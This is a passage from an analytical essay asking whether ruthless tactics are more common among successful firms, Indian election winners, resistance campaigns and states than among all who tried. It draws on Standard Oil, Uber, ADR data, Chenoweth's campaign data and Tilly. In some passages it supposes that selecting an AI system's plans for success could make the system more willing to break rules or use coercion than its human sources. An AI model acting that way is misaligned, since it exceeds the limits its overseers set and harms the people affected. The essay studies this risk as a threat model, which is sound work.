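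Standard, the largest refiner, made the agreement work by moving its shipments between railways so that each kept its agreed share. This left the railways little to gain from cheating. In return, they charged other refiners higher rates, which helped Standard buy existing refiners and kept new ones out. Whenever the cartel broke down, Standard lost its power over prices.

On this account, a refiner who faced high freight charges might sell to Standard willingly, and even be glad of the price, because the business was worth less to anyone else. The sales in McGee's evidence could therefore have been voluntary and still have resulted from pressure.

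Historians and economists haven't settled why Standard Oil succeeded. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls Granitz and Klein's theory the dominant one but considers the company's success poorly understood. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, reports near-universal agreement that favourable railway rates were crucial to Standard's growth. He also describes an opposing view of why Standard got those rates, in which the railways gave it discounts because its large shipments were cheaper to carry. Lower carrying costs could explain ordinary discounts, but they are a less natural explanation for *drawbacks*, the payments that Standard received in some years on oil its competitors shipped, according to Crane in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*

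In all of these accounts, Standard accumulated power by buying more than a hundred refineries, but the accounts differ on how much coercion it used. Rule-breaking is even harder to count, because Congress didn't ban railway rebates until 1887 or monopolisation until 1890. A count of only federal violations would therefore include little from the decade when Standard became dominant.

The case also shows why successful firms need to be compared with failed ones. A refiner named Lewis Irwin testified that in the early 1870s "everybody got drawbacks". If he was right, drawbacks were about as common among successful refiners as among refiners in general (a lift of about 1), though Standard may have received larger ones. Another witness said refiners had also tried more than once to fix prices together, but the agreements collapsed when members broke them. Collusion was therefore also common among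 refiners that never dominated the industry. Unlike them, Standard had enough oil to hold an agreement together, so collusion may have worked for Standard mainly because of its size.

### Uber and other ventures that defied regulators

Uber is a more recent example of a company that grew by ignoring rules. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. That October, city and state regulators ordered the company, then called UberCab, to stop. It removed "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 California's regulator fined Uber and two newer rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, $20,000 each, and in 2013 it created a legal category that allowed all three to operate. Uber went public in 2019 at a valuation of more than $75 billion.

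Uber also used deception. In 2017 the New York Times reported that the company had a tool called Greyball, which showed a fake version of the app to officials who were trying to catch its drivers.

Sidecar had defied the same regulator as Uber in the same city, but it closed its ride service at the end of 2015, so ignoring the licensing rules can't explain why Uber won and Sidecar lost. Sidecar's founder, Sunil Paul, blamed Uber's much greater funding and what he called its anti-competitive behaviour. Ignoring the rules could still have been necessary for success on Uber's scale. Taxi Magic, an older app that sent only licensed taxis, remained far smaller.

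Ventures in other industries have also defied the rules and failed. Napster let people share copyrighted music, shut down its service in 2001 after losing in court, and went bankrupt the next year. Aereo streamed broadcast television without paying the broadcasters, arguing that its tiny individual antennas made this legal. The Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2014, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November. Bird put rental scooters on the streets of Santa Monica in 2017 without the city's approval, reached a valuation of more than $2 billion, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Its failure had more to do with the cost of running scooters than with regulators.

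In the famous cases, defying the rules sometimes preceded great success and sometimes ruin. These cases can't be used to estimate how often either happens, because ventures that regulators stopped in their first month rarely make the news.

The lift also depends on which plans are in the base distribution. If the task is to run a ride service with private cars in California in 2012, nearly every plan involves breaking the licensing rules, so rule-breaking has a lift of about 1 even if no one could have succeeded without it. If the task is to build a large urban transport business, most plans would follow the rules, and Uber and Lyft would be evidence of a high lift. Selecting successful plans for the second task could therefore make a system much more willing to break rules than the people it learned from. A system built for the first task would be willing to break them before any selection.

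### What a proper test would need

To measure how much more common ruthless tactics are among successful firms than among firms in general, a study would start with every firm that entered a market, including those that closed within months. Business registrations and applications for funding or licences could identify these firms. Researchers would record each firm's tactics in its first year or two, before anyone knew how it would turn out, and its results ten years later. This would separate crimes committed before a firm succeeded from those committed afterward.

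The researchers would also record each firm's money and connections at the start, count each kind of tactic separately, and examine the worst failures as closely as the best successes. They couldn't rely on complaints or convictions, because successful firms may attract more scrutiny. Random inspections would be better. They could also compare the more and less successful firms within a group that suddenly came under intense scrutiny, as Andersen's former clients did. If the scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud in the group, differences in detection couldn't explain the result. But Andersen had fewer than 500 large clients, so the top 1% would be about five firms.

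Even a complete list of entrants would have to be long to show whether ruthless tactics are more common among the most successful firms. Suppose that 5% of entrants use some ruthless tactic and that it has no connection with success. With 1,000 entrants, the top 1% contains ten firms, and there is a 9% chance that two or more of them used the tactic. Two out of ten is four times the rate among all entrants, so a striking result could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 entrants, the top 1% contains 100 firms, and the chance of finding even twice the overall rate or more falls to about 3%.

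## Candidates with criminal cases in Indian elections

Indian general elections provide a nearly complete list of entrants, which research on firms lacks. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that everyone who stands for national or state office must file a sworn statement of their criminal record, wealth and education. Winners and losers all file before the vote, so the result can't influence what they declare. Candidates must list convictions and any pending cases in which a judge has decided to proceed with a charge. *Candidate Selection by Parties* (Magesan, Szabó and Ujhelyi, 2024) compares that decision to an indictment in the United States.

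The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), an election watchdog, compiles the statements. Its *Lok Sabha Elections 2024* (2024) covers 8,337 of the 8,360 candidates in that year's election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Each constituency elects one member, so it is clear who succeeded. The alleged offences range from hate speech to murder, so the data are relevant to rule-breaking and coercion, but they don't help in studying power accumulation because every winner gains an office.

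### The lift in 2024

ADR found that 1,643 of the 8,337 candidates (19.7%) had declared at least one criminal case. According to its companion release on the winners, 251 of the 543 successful candidates (46.2%) had done so. The lift is therefore 46.2 / 19.7, or about 2.3. Win rates give the same lift, since 15.3% of candidates with cases won, compared with 6.5% of all candidates. The win rate for candidates without cases was 4.4%.

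Because 6.5% of candidates won, the 1/q ceiling on lift is about 15. But almost a fifth of all candidates had a criminal case, so the limit for that trait is 5.1.

ADR's counts for earlier elections give similar results.

| Election | Candidates with cases | Winners with cases | Lift, any case | Lift, serious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 15% | 30% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2014 | 17% | 34% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
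| 2019 | 19% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 20% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.2 |

ADR's "serious" cases include murder, attempted murder, rape and kidnapping. In 2024, 14% of candidates with serious cases won, compared with 18% of those with only lesser ones. If a reputation for violence won elections, we would expect serious cases to have the higher lift. Attempted murder had a lift of 2.4 (27 winners among 173 candidates), while crimes against women had a lift of only 1.2 (15 among 197).

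Candidates who declared a conviction did best of all, with 27 of 98 winning, a lift of 4.2. But they tend to be people with light or old sentences, because a prison sentence of two years or more generally bars someone from standing until six years after their release (Jeelani, 2024).

The number of cases matters more than their seriousness. Dutta and Gupta (2014), in *How Indian Voters Respond to Candidates with Criminal Charges*, counted candidates' cases in the 2009 election across 20 states. About 5% of candidates with no cases won, compared with 12% of those with one case, 15% of those with two to four, and 23% of those with ten or more. The additional cases may not have caused the higher win rates, because someone who has spent thirty years in politics has had more time to collect both cases and supporters.

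### Winners and runners-up

Most candidates in an Indian election have no chance of winning. About 15 people stood in each constituency in 2009, and independents averaged less than 1% of the vote. Comparing winners with all other candidates therefore shows how serious contenders differ from the rest, which may have little to do with why one serious contender beats another.

ADR's *Analysis of Vote Share, Margin of Victory and Representativeness of Winners* (2024) covers 542 constituencies, leaving out one where the winner had no opponent. A winner with criminal cases beat a runner-up without any in 112 constituencies, and the reverse happened in 132. So when only one of the top two had a criminal case, that person won 46% of the time. In 2019, each outcome happened in 115 constituencies, according to Counterview (2019).

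The same counts imply that 139 of the 251 winners with cases in 2024 must have beaten a runner-up who also had cases. Another 132 runners-up with cases lost to winners without cases. In total, 271 runners-up had cases, which is exactly half of them and slightly more than the 46% of winners. Among candidates who finished third or lower, the share was only about 15%. Criminal cases are therefore common among candidates who come close to winning as well as those who win.

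A stricter definition of success doesn't raise the share with criminal cases either. Of the 279 winners who took at least half the vote in 2024, 106 (38%) had cases, compared with 55% of those who won with less than half. The lift is therefore 1.9 for winners with at least half the vote, down from 2.3 for all winners.

The popularity of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the national government, explains only about a quarter of this fall from 46% to 38%. The BJP won most of the majorities, and a smaller share of its winners had cases than in most other large parties. But if winners with and without cases had been equally likely to get a majority within each party, about 44% of the majority winners would still have had cases. Parties may also prefer to run candidates with cases in close contests, where few people win a majority whatever their record.

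### Party tickets

If the concentration doesn't arise between second place and first, it must arise earlier. The obvious place to look is how parties choose candidates, because a major party's nomination, or ticket, improves a candidate's chance of winning far more than any personal quality does. In 2024 the BJP had 5% of the candidates and 44% of the winners, so its share of winners was more than eight times its share of candidates.

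The next table covers the BJP, Congress (its main national rival) and two large regional parties. The candidate figures for the regional parties come from LatestLY's *191 BJP, 143 Cong LS Poll Candidates Face Criminal Cases*, and the rest come from ADR.

| Party | Candidates with cases | Winners with cases | Win rate with cases | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BJP | 43% (191 of 440) | 39% (94 of 240) | 49% | 59% |
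| Congress | 44% (143 of 327) | 49% (49 of 99) | 34% | 27% |
| Samajwadi Party | 56% (40 of 71) | 57% (21 of 37) | 53% | 52% |
| Trinamool Congress | 42% (20 of 48) | 45% (13 of 29) | 65% | 57% |
| All four | 44% (394 of 886) | 44% (177 of 405) | 45% | 46% |

These four parties won three-quarters of the seats. Their candidates were 2.3 times as likely as candidates in general to have a criminal case, and their winners were no more likely to have one than their losers. The high share of criminal cases among these parties' winners was therefore already present among their candidates before the vote. Within the BJP, candidates with cases did worse than those without, while within Congress they did better. The Congress difference is small enough to be chance, and the BJP difference is of borderline statistical significance.

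The remaining 138 winners are harder to interpret because their group combines smaller regional parties, in which almost half the candidates had cases, with thousands of independents, of whom 14% did. If all 138 had belonged to the regional parties and cases had made no difference within them, about 63 would have had cases. The actual number was 74, so candidates with cases may have had a modest advantage in some of these parties.

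Equal win rates within a party don't prove that a criminal case has no effect on voters. A party wants to win each seat, so it should nominate an accused candidate only where that person would do at least as well as the alternative. If it chose well, accused candidates and those without cases could win equally often, even though swapping them would lose seats. Parties could also be giving one group the harder seats.

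How much the share of candidates with criminal cases rises among winners depends more on which candidates are counted at the start than on any of the above. The share more than doubles when the starting group is everyone who stood, but among candidates of the four large parties it is 44% both before and after narrowing to winners. Much of the selection happens before a person counts as a serious candidate, and the record omits people who wanted a party ticket and didn't get one.

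### Money and incumbency

Wealth is the main rival explanation. In ADR's data, people with assets of at least one crore (ten million rupees, or about $120,000 in 2024) were 31% of the candidates and 93% of the winners, a lift of 3.0. About 19.6% of them won, compared with 0.7% of other candidates.

Wealth has a higher lift than criminal cases, so it could in principle explain the whole concentration of candidates with cases among winners. But about 77% of the candidates with cases would need to have assets of at least one crore rupees. ADR doesn't report this figure in its releases, but it does report the share of wealthy candidates in each type of party. If wealth and criminal cases were unrelated within each type, about 42% of the candidates with cases would be that wealthy, and wealth would give them a lift of only 1.3.

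The true share is probably higher than 42%, because accused politicians tend to be richer. Fair Observer reports that among more than 45,000 candidates in state elections between 2003 and 2009, median assets were about 400,000 rupees for those without charges and 1.1 million for those with them. Wealth therefore probably explains a good part of accused candidates' electoral advantage, but probably not all of it. A finer measure of wealth might explain more, since 42% of the winners in 2024 had at least ten crore (100 million) rupees.

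Like criminal cases, wealth matters much less once a candidate has a major party's ticket. About 92% of BJP candidates had a crore, as did 95% of BJP winners. For Congress the figures were 89% and 93%. Wealth seems to help a little in contests between the top two candidates. In 2024, 54 winners with a crore beat runners-up without one, while 31 winners without a crore beat runners-up who had one. In 2019 the numbers were 54 and 48.

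Sitting members have an even larger advantage. In 2024, 324 of them stood again and 214 won, a lift of about 10. Dutta and Gupta found that 10% of candidates with at least two cases in 2009 were sitting members, compared with 4% of other candidates. *Who Wins in the Indian Parliament Election* (2014), which analysed 8,070 candidates from the same election, also found that wealth, criminal charges and incumbency tended to go together. Some of these members' cases may date from after they first won, much as some firms broke the law after they had succeeded.

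### Why parties want accused candidates

Milan Vaishnav, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has given the best-known explanation of why so many Indian politicians have criminal cases. In *Crooks Win Votes* (Vaishnav, 2017), he reports that over three general elections, from 2004 to 2014, 6% of clean candidates won, compared with just over 17% of those with any charge and 18% of those with a serious one. (ADR's counts give about 14% for any charge in 2009 and 13% in 2014, so either 2004 was very different or Vaishnav counted differently.)

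In his account, parties choose candidates with criminal cases partly because they can finance their own campaigns, which are expensive. A party may therefore gain from a candidate who wins no extra votes, since it can spend the money it saves in another constituency. *Market for Criminality* (2011) uses data on almost every candidate for state office between 2003 and 2009 to show that wealth and "muscle" go together.

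Vaishnav also explains why criminals wanted to stand for office. While Congress dominated Indian politics, they worked for its politicians in return for protection. Governments then became less secure. Vaishnav's *Money And Muscle In Indian Politics* reports that voters re-elected 85% of incumbent state governments between 1951 and 1966, but only 54% between 1967 and 1979. A patron who might lose the next election couldn't promise protection, so criminals ran for office themselves. Officeholders can also delay their own trials, for example by having officials transferred.

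In this account, some people seek office because they face criminal charges. Someone who faces prison has more to gain from a seat than an honest rival does, and should be willing to pay more for a party ticket. Parties would then nominate many accused people even if their alleged crimes won them no votes.

Magesan and colleagues tried to separate what parties want from what voters want, using the 2009 and 2014 elections in 232 constituencies. They first estimated how voters respond to a candidate's education, wealth, religion and criminal record, which let them predict the result if a party had chosen someone else. They then asked what preferences would explain the two main alliances' actual choices, using candidates in state elections as a stand-in for the people the alliances could have nominated.

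Both alliances behaved as if they gained something besides votes from accused candidates, which fits Vaishnav's account of money and networks. They also responded to each other. When one alliance chose an accused candidate, the other's best hope of winning was often to do the same. A simulated ban on such candidates left both alliances better off in 34% of constituencies, because each could choose someone it preferred without being at a disadvantage. Competition can thus make a tactic common among winners even when both sides would rather give it up.

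These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that a party chooses its candidate in each constituency separately. The model also treats "criminal" candidates as relatively wealthy, so it can't entirely separate the attraction of a criminal record from that of money.

### Whether voters mind

Vaishnav thinks many voters choose accused candidates "not despite their dubious record but because of it", as The Wire puts it in a review of his book *When Crime Pays*. Where the state fails to provide services or settle disputes fairly, a feared local figure can do so instead. *Caste Politics, Credibility and Criminality* adds that this support is strongest where castes or communities compete for local dominance, since each wants someone who will protect its position.

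Dutta and Gupta instead argue that voters penalise candidates for criminal charges, but that accused candidates overcome the penalty because they are richer. To exclude some of the frivolous charges, they counted candidates as accused only if they faced at least two charges. These candidates averaged 15.4% of the vote in 2009, compared with 5.9% for everyone else. These averages don't show how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for party, constituency, wealth, education and incumbency.

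Their first analysis still found that accused candidates got more votes. They then let the effect of charges depend on how many rivals among the constituency's top four candidates also faced charges, and again the results did not suggest a penalty. An accused candidate with no accused rivals in that group had about 14% higher odds of receiving a vote, a difference not distinguishable from zero, and each accused rival in the group raised those odds by about a third.

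The penalty appears only when the analysis also lets the effect of charges depend on the candidate's wealth, and the reported penalty is for a candidate with almost no assets. It shrinks as wealth rises, and accused candidates are richer than average. The study is therefore good evidence that charges hurt poor candidates, but weaker evidence that they hurt the typical accused candidate of a major party. The almost even contests between winners and runners-up in 2019 and 2024 also suggest that any overall penalty is small.

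Dutta and Gupta's account and Vaishnav's could both be right in different places. If voters reward a strongman where two castes are fighting for control and punish him elsewhere, the average effect nationally could be close to zero. The simulated ban offers some support for Vaishnav's account, because it reduced both main alliances' chances of winning and raised the vote for other parties. Some voters seemed to support a main party only when it ran an accused candidate.

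Candidates might also win by frightening their rivals' supporters into staying home. Dutta and Gupta found no sign that turnout in 2009 was lower where more accused candidates stood, but other researchers have found lower turnout.

### What a declared case records

A pending case is only an accusation, and Indian courts are slow. Of the 1,155 candidates in 2009 who faced charges, courts had convicted only 15. Some of the others must be innocent, and some charges come from political rivals or from ordinary political activity such as protests. *Do Criminally Accused Politicians Affect* opens with a press quotation about politicians, seen locally as heroes, who break the law while protesting against the authorities.

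Since 2020, the Supreme Court has required parties to explain why they chose a candidate with a criminal case over one without. In state elections in 2023, parties often answered that the cases were politically motivated or that the candidate was popular. The Association for Democratic Reforms dismisses these reasons as baseless, but some of the cases probably are political. Onmanorama reports that every Congress candidate in Kerala in 2024 had a criminal case. This is more likely to be because political activity in Kerala often leads to criminal cases than because Congress lacked law-abiding candidates.

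This could account for a large part of the lift. Nobody has much reason to file a false complaint against an independent who will get 200 votes, and few independents lead large protests. Suppose that politicians in the four large parties were no more criminal than independents, 14% of whom had cases, but that protests and rivals' complaints led to cases against 35% of the remaining 86%. About 44% of the large parties' candidates would then have cases, even if the parties had no preference for criminals, and 44% is the actual figure.

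Protests and false charges from rivals are unlikely to explain the whole gap between party candidates and independents. Both can lead to serious cases, but they should produce lesser charges more easily. Yet the gap is nearly as large for serious cases as for cases in general. Thirty per cent of BJP candidates and 27% of Congress candidates had a serious case, compared with 11% of independents.

The statements also don't record how anyone campaigned. A candidate may have won by visiting every village despite a twenty-year-old kidnapping charge, or bought thousands of votes without facing any charges.

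## Protest movements, rulers and states in political history

India's candidates compete for power in elections. Movements that try to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying army or found a new state usually work outside elections, and many turn to violence. If violence helps, it could be more common among the movements that succeed than among all those that try.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900

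The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a list of 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including ones that failed. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) reports that nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to achieve at least some of their goals. An earlier article, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), puts the success rates at 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

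In the 2011 study, a campaign counted as a full success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had a clear effect on the outcome. The Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation doesn't count as a full success, because German troops left as a result of the Allied victory. In the 2008 article, the time limit was two years from the campaign's end.

Campaigns counted as nonviolent if they relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, and as violent if they involved significant violence, such as bombings, shootings or kidnappings. These categories have little to do with whether a campaign obeyed the law. Governments often ban strikes and sit-ins, so nearly every campaign on the list probably broke rules, which would give rule-breaking a lift of about 1. The list also doesn't cover deception, so it is evidence about only one ruthless tactic, coercion by physical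 force.

Many campaigns are hard to classify because peaceful and armed groups opposed the same government at the same time. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) divides the 106 nonviolent campaigns by whether an armed group was active alongside them. Its counts, combined with the 26% success rate for violent campaigns, give the following lifts.

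| Type of campaign | Campaigns | Full successes | Success rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 217 | about 56 | 26% | 0.74 |
| Nonviolent, but with an armed wing | 29 | 12 | 41% | 1.2 |
| Nonviolent, with a separate armed group in the country | 19 | 10 | 53% | 1.5 |
| Nonviolent, with no armed group alongside | 58 | 35 | 60% | 1.7 |
| All | 323 | about 113 | 35% | 1 |

Violent campaigns were 67% of all campaigns but only about half of the successful ones. Counting campaigns with an armed wing as violent makes little difference. The combined group made up 76% of all campaigns and 60% of the successful ones, a lift (share of successes divided by share of all campaigns) of 0.79.

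About a third of all campaigns succeeded, so selecting the successful ones is a much milder filter than keeping the top 1%. Even if every successful campaign had been violent, the lift of violence would have been only 1.5, because two-thirds of all campaigns were violent.

The advantage of nonviolence depended on the campaign's goal. It was large for campaigns to change a government and slight for campaigns over territory, such as those to end an occupation. But no nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, while 4 of the 41 violent ones did. A sample of only the successful secession campaigns would therefore be entirely violent, even though more than 90% of the violent campaigns failed.

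Chenoweth and Stephan left out military coups because they were interested in people outside the state. Coups do much better than insurgencies. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and in about half of them the plotters took power and held it for at least a week. Adding these to the 323 campaigns raises the lift of using or threatening force from 0.74 to 0.96, because coups and violent campaigns then make up 86% of the attempts and 83% of the successes. This is a rough calculation, since the two lists cover different years and define success differently. But it shows that the lift depends heavily on whose plans are in the base distribution, since military officers can plan coups and most protesters can't.

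### Why peaceful campaigns did better

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because they attract more people. Joining a strike takes less courage, fitness and commitment than joining a guerrilla army, and nonviolent campaigns have on average involved eleven times as large a share of the population as armed rebellions. A large movement can disrupt more of the economy, and its members are more likely to have friends and relatives among the government's supporters. Governments also find it harder to justify shooting unarmed people, and shooting them can bring more people onto the streets.

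Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The security forces changed sides in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But after adjusting for other differences, Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect of nonviolence on such defections.

Armed groups may also put people off joining peaceful protests. Chenoweth and Schock estimate that, in countries of the same size, nonviolent campaigns had about 100,000 participants at their peak when no armed group was active and about 50,000 when one was. They caution that activists may instead have taken up arms because few people came to the protests. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 46% of the time with an armed group and 60% of the time without one, a difference small enough to be chance.

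Rulers' plans are harder to learn from, because virtually all of the nonviolent campaigns faced violent repression at some point. Rulers who survived and rulers who fell had almost all used violence, so repression has a lift of about 1, meaning it was about as common among the rulers who survived as among all the rulers. A system that imitated rulers facing such campaigns would be violent even before anyone filtered its plans for success.

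### Failures that the list may have missed

The list could be missing many nonviolent failures, because a peaceful movement that collapses in its first month may never make the news, while a failed armed rising leaves people dead. This survivorship bias would make nonviolence look better than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge the problem and asked experts to suggest missing cases. They point out that the list also omits violent campaigns that governments crushed early. One of their main sources on civil wars includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

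Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such gaps could matter. He reran the book's eight main statistical analyses, which adjust for factors such as government type and population size. The advantage of nonviolence was not distinguishable from zero in three of them. He then took the most thorough analysis in which the advantage was still statistically significant and added invented nonviolent failures that resembled real ones. Adding one was usually enough to make the result insignificant.

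This is less damaging than it sounds, because that analysis also adjusts for the number of participants. If nonviolence works by attracting people, comparing campaigns of equal size removes much of its effect. When Dworschak dropped this adjustment, the result usually held even with as many as 17 extra failures. But that version may exaggerate the effect, since a movement that is already large may find it easier to remain peaceful. Dworschak concludes that the book's statistics neither firmly establish that nonviolence works better nor show that violence does.

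His criticism is about whether nonviolence causes success. Nonviolent campaigns' higher success rate can be calculated without any adjustments, and that finding is much harder to overturn. With 57 successes, nonviolent campaigns would have the same success rate as violent ones only if the list had missed more than 110 nonviolent failures and no violent ones.

The known gaps are smaller than that. Dworschak cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who identified 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded, about the same rate as for violent campaigns. If five other regions each had the same gap, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns would fall from 54% to 44%, still well above the 26% rate for violent campaigns.

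Another criticism is that the label "nonviolent" covers too much. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, argues that researchers should take account of unarmed violence and violence in response to attacks. After adding omitted cases and nineteenth-century campaigns, he puts the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accept that he raises valuable points. His distinction matters to anyone learning from successful campaigns, because a protest that won after a week of stone-throwing would count as a peaceful success in the original data.

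### Falling success rates

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 303 were violent. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. If about half of the completed campaigns were violent, as in the full list, violent campaigns succeeded about 0.7 times as often as completed campaigns overall (a lift of about 0.7).

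Nonviolent and violent campaigns have both become less successful. From the 1960s to about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth and Shay (2022), in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the decline for nonviolent campaigns to 2001.

Peaceful protest has become less likely to work, but violent campaigns have become even rarer among successes, relative to their share of attempts. Violent campaigns are now the minority. If they made up between a tenth and a half of campaigns since 2010, the lift of violence (its share of successes divided by its share of attempts) was between about 0.25 and 0.4.

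Governments may have learned how to defeat protests, for example by infiltrating them and provoking violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Organisers also rely more on demonstrations, which are quick to arrange online but less disruptive than general strikes. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe has risen from about a third to more than half. If government agents started some of that violence, its presence in failed campaigns partly reflects how determined the government was to win, and is weaker evidence about the protesters' own plans.

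Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab gives a bleaker figure, with about nine in ten mass movements calling for democracy since 2010 having lost. The gap may come partly from different definitions of success. Breza Race Maksimovic (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, observes that mass movements topple dictators but struggle to secure democracy afterwards. A movement that removed one dictator and got another would count as a success under Chenoweth's definition but not under a stricter one.

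### American protest groups that used force

An older study, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), points the other way. The sociologist William Gamson examined 53 groups, chosen at random from those that challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Most wanted something more modest than a new government, such as recognition for a trade union. One of his measures of success was whether a group won new advantages for the people it represented.

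Eight of the groups used violence, and six of them (75%) won new advantages. Of the 38 groups that were not involved in violence, 20 (53%) won new advantages. The other seven suffered violence without using it, and none of them won any. The groups that used violence were 15% of the sample and 23% of the successes, a lift of about 1.5.

Eight groups is a very small sample, and if violence had made no difference, there would still have been an 11% chance that six or more of them would succeed. The result also depends on separating attackers from victims. If Gamson had recorded only whether each group's campaign involved violence, the groups with violent campaigns would have been 28% of all groups and 23% of the successful ones, a lift of 0.8.

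Gamson didn't think violence explained these groups' success. It was usually secondary to strikes and other pressure, and groups tended to use it when they were growing and confident. Groups that were attacked tended to be weak, and their opponents attacked them because they could do so safely. If he was right, strength explains both the violence and the success, much as wealth could in the example of the thousand market plans.

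Other sociologists reanalysed Gamson's data. Jack Goldstone argued in 1980 that neither organisation nor tactics had much effect after accounting for a group's aims, and that groups tended to win during national crises. In 1979, William Steedly and John Foley found that willingness to use sanctions was associated with success, but less important than limited goals, allies and the absence of internal splits. In 1992, Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof also found that aims and unity mattered most. The data cover only 53 groups, too few to separate the effects of many causes that tend to occur together.

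Chenoweth and Stephan object that Gamson seems to conflate force with violence, and that findings about American groups may not apply elsewhere. The difference in goals may matter more than either objection. A union that fights strike-breakers wants a concession its employer can afford, while an insurgent army threatens the lives of the people who would have to give in. The low lift of violence in revolutions therefore doesn't rule out a higher lift in ordinary disputes, which are closer to most tasks people would give an AI system.

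### States that survived by making war

Competition between states lasts for centuries, much longer than a campaign. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and only about 25 in 1900. During that period, no rule prevented states from destroying their rivals, as there would be in an election.

Tilly summed up his explanation as "war made the state, and the state made war". It starts with a ruler who wants to defeat a rival and needs money for soldiers. Collecting taxes requires officials, records and a way to punish people who refuse to pay. Once these are in place, the ruler can pay for a larger army and conquer more people to tax. Rulers who couldn't raise enough money lost their land to those who could. In a 1985 essay, Tilly compared the process to a protection racket, since rulers often charged their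 subjects for defence against dangers the rulers had helped to create.

Historians often contrast Prussia with Poland. Prussia's rulers built an efficient tax system and a large army in a poor territory. Poland's nobles kept their king short of money and soldiers, and between 1772 and 1795 Prussia, Russia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves.

If this account is right, war could have been necessary for survival and still have a low lift, because the losers made war too. Burgundy, for example, was one of Europe's most ambitious powers until its duke, Charles the Bold, died in battle in 1477 and his lands were broken up. If 80% of the 500 units had fought wars of conquest, the lift would be only 1.25 even if every survivor had fought them. Effective taxation was rarer than war, so it could have had a much higher lift. It was also less obviously ruthless, although it usually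 rested on coercion.

Critics doubt that war was the main reason some states survived and others disappeared. Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), argues that territorial states displaced city leagues partly because they were better at standardising trade and keeping agreements, and because their rulers preferred to deal with similar states. Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), found that small states remained common long after war had become expensive, especially in Europe's rich urban regions. Many states also disappeared through marriage and inheritance.

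Location also affects whether states survive. Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), found that states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear. Poland had three powerful neighbours and few natural barriers, while the sea protected England. A historian who compared the two countries' taxes without considering their borders would overstate the effect of taxation on their survival.

### One aggressive neighbour

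Andrew Schmookler made a more general argument in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines several peaceful tribes living within reach of one another. If one starts to conquer its neighbours, a threatened tribe may be destroyed, be absorbed, flee, or arm itself in defence. The first three outcomes leave its land to the aggressor, and defence works only if the tribe becomes more like the aggressor. Power therefore spreads in every case, even if nearly everyone would have preferred peace.

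The argument doesn't require most people, or even most societies, to be ruthless, since one aggressor among a hundred tribes could be enough. An ordinary filter selects a subset of the original plans, but here the surviving tribes have changed their plans in response to the aggressor. If all of them are now armed, being armed has a lift of 1 among current societies. Its lift is high only in comparison with the tribes as they were before the first attack. Parties in India faced similar pressure when a rival's choice of an accused candidate made it worthwhile to choose one too.

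Threatened societies can also join forces. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Schmookler could fairly answer that the members of a coalition still need armies, so they too have adopted the ways of power. But an army that fights only in defence is quite different from one that conquers, and if we count both as the spread of power, we learn little about how aggressive the survivors will be. If aggressors regularly provoke coalitions that destroy them, selection could favour societies that are strong, good at keeping allies and slow to attack.

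Military power also depends on cooperation. An army needs people who will pay taxes, obey orders and risk their lives for strangers, so war may select for trust within a society as well as for violence towards outsiders. Competition also weakens when other states protect weak ones. Fazal found that states have rarely disappeared since 1945, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest. Schmookler presents his kind of selection as a problem of anarchy, since it requires that nobody can enforce peace. It is therefore much weaker evidence about careers or companies, where courts and police can punish an aggressor.

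The parable rests on reasoning rather than a survey of societies. Testing it would require knowing how aggressive early societies were before they met one another, including those that vanished without leaving written records.

### Lyndon Johnson's 87 votes

Robert Caro's *Means of Ascent* (1990), the second volume of his biography of Lyndon Johnson, centres on the 1948 race for a US Senate seat in Texas. Johnson, then a congressman, faced former governor Coke Stevenson in the run-off for the Democratic nomination, which practically guaranteed the seat in Texas at that time. Johnson won the run-off by 87 votes out of nearly a million.

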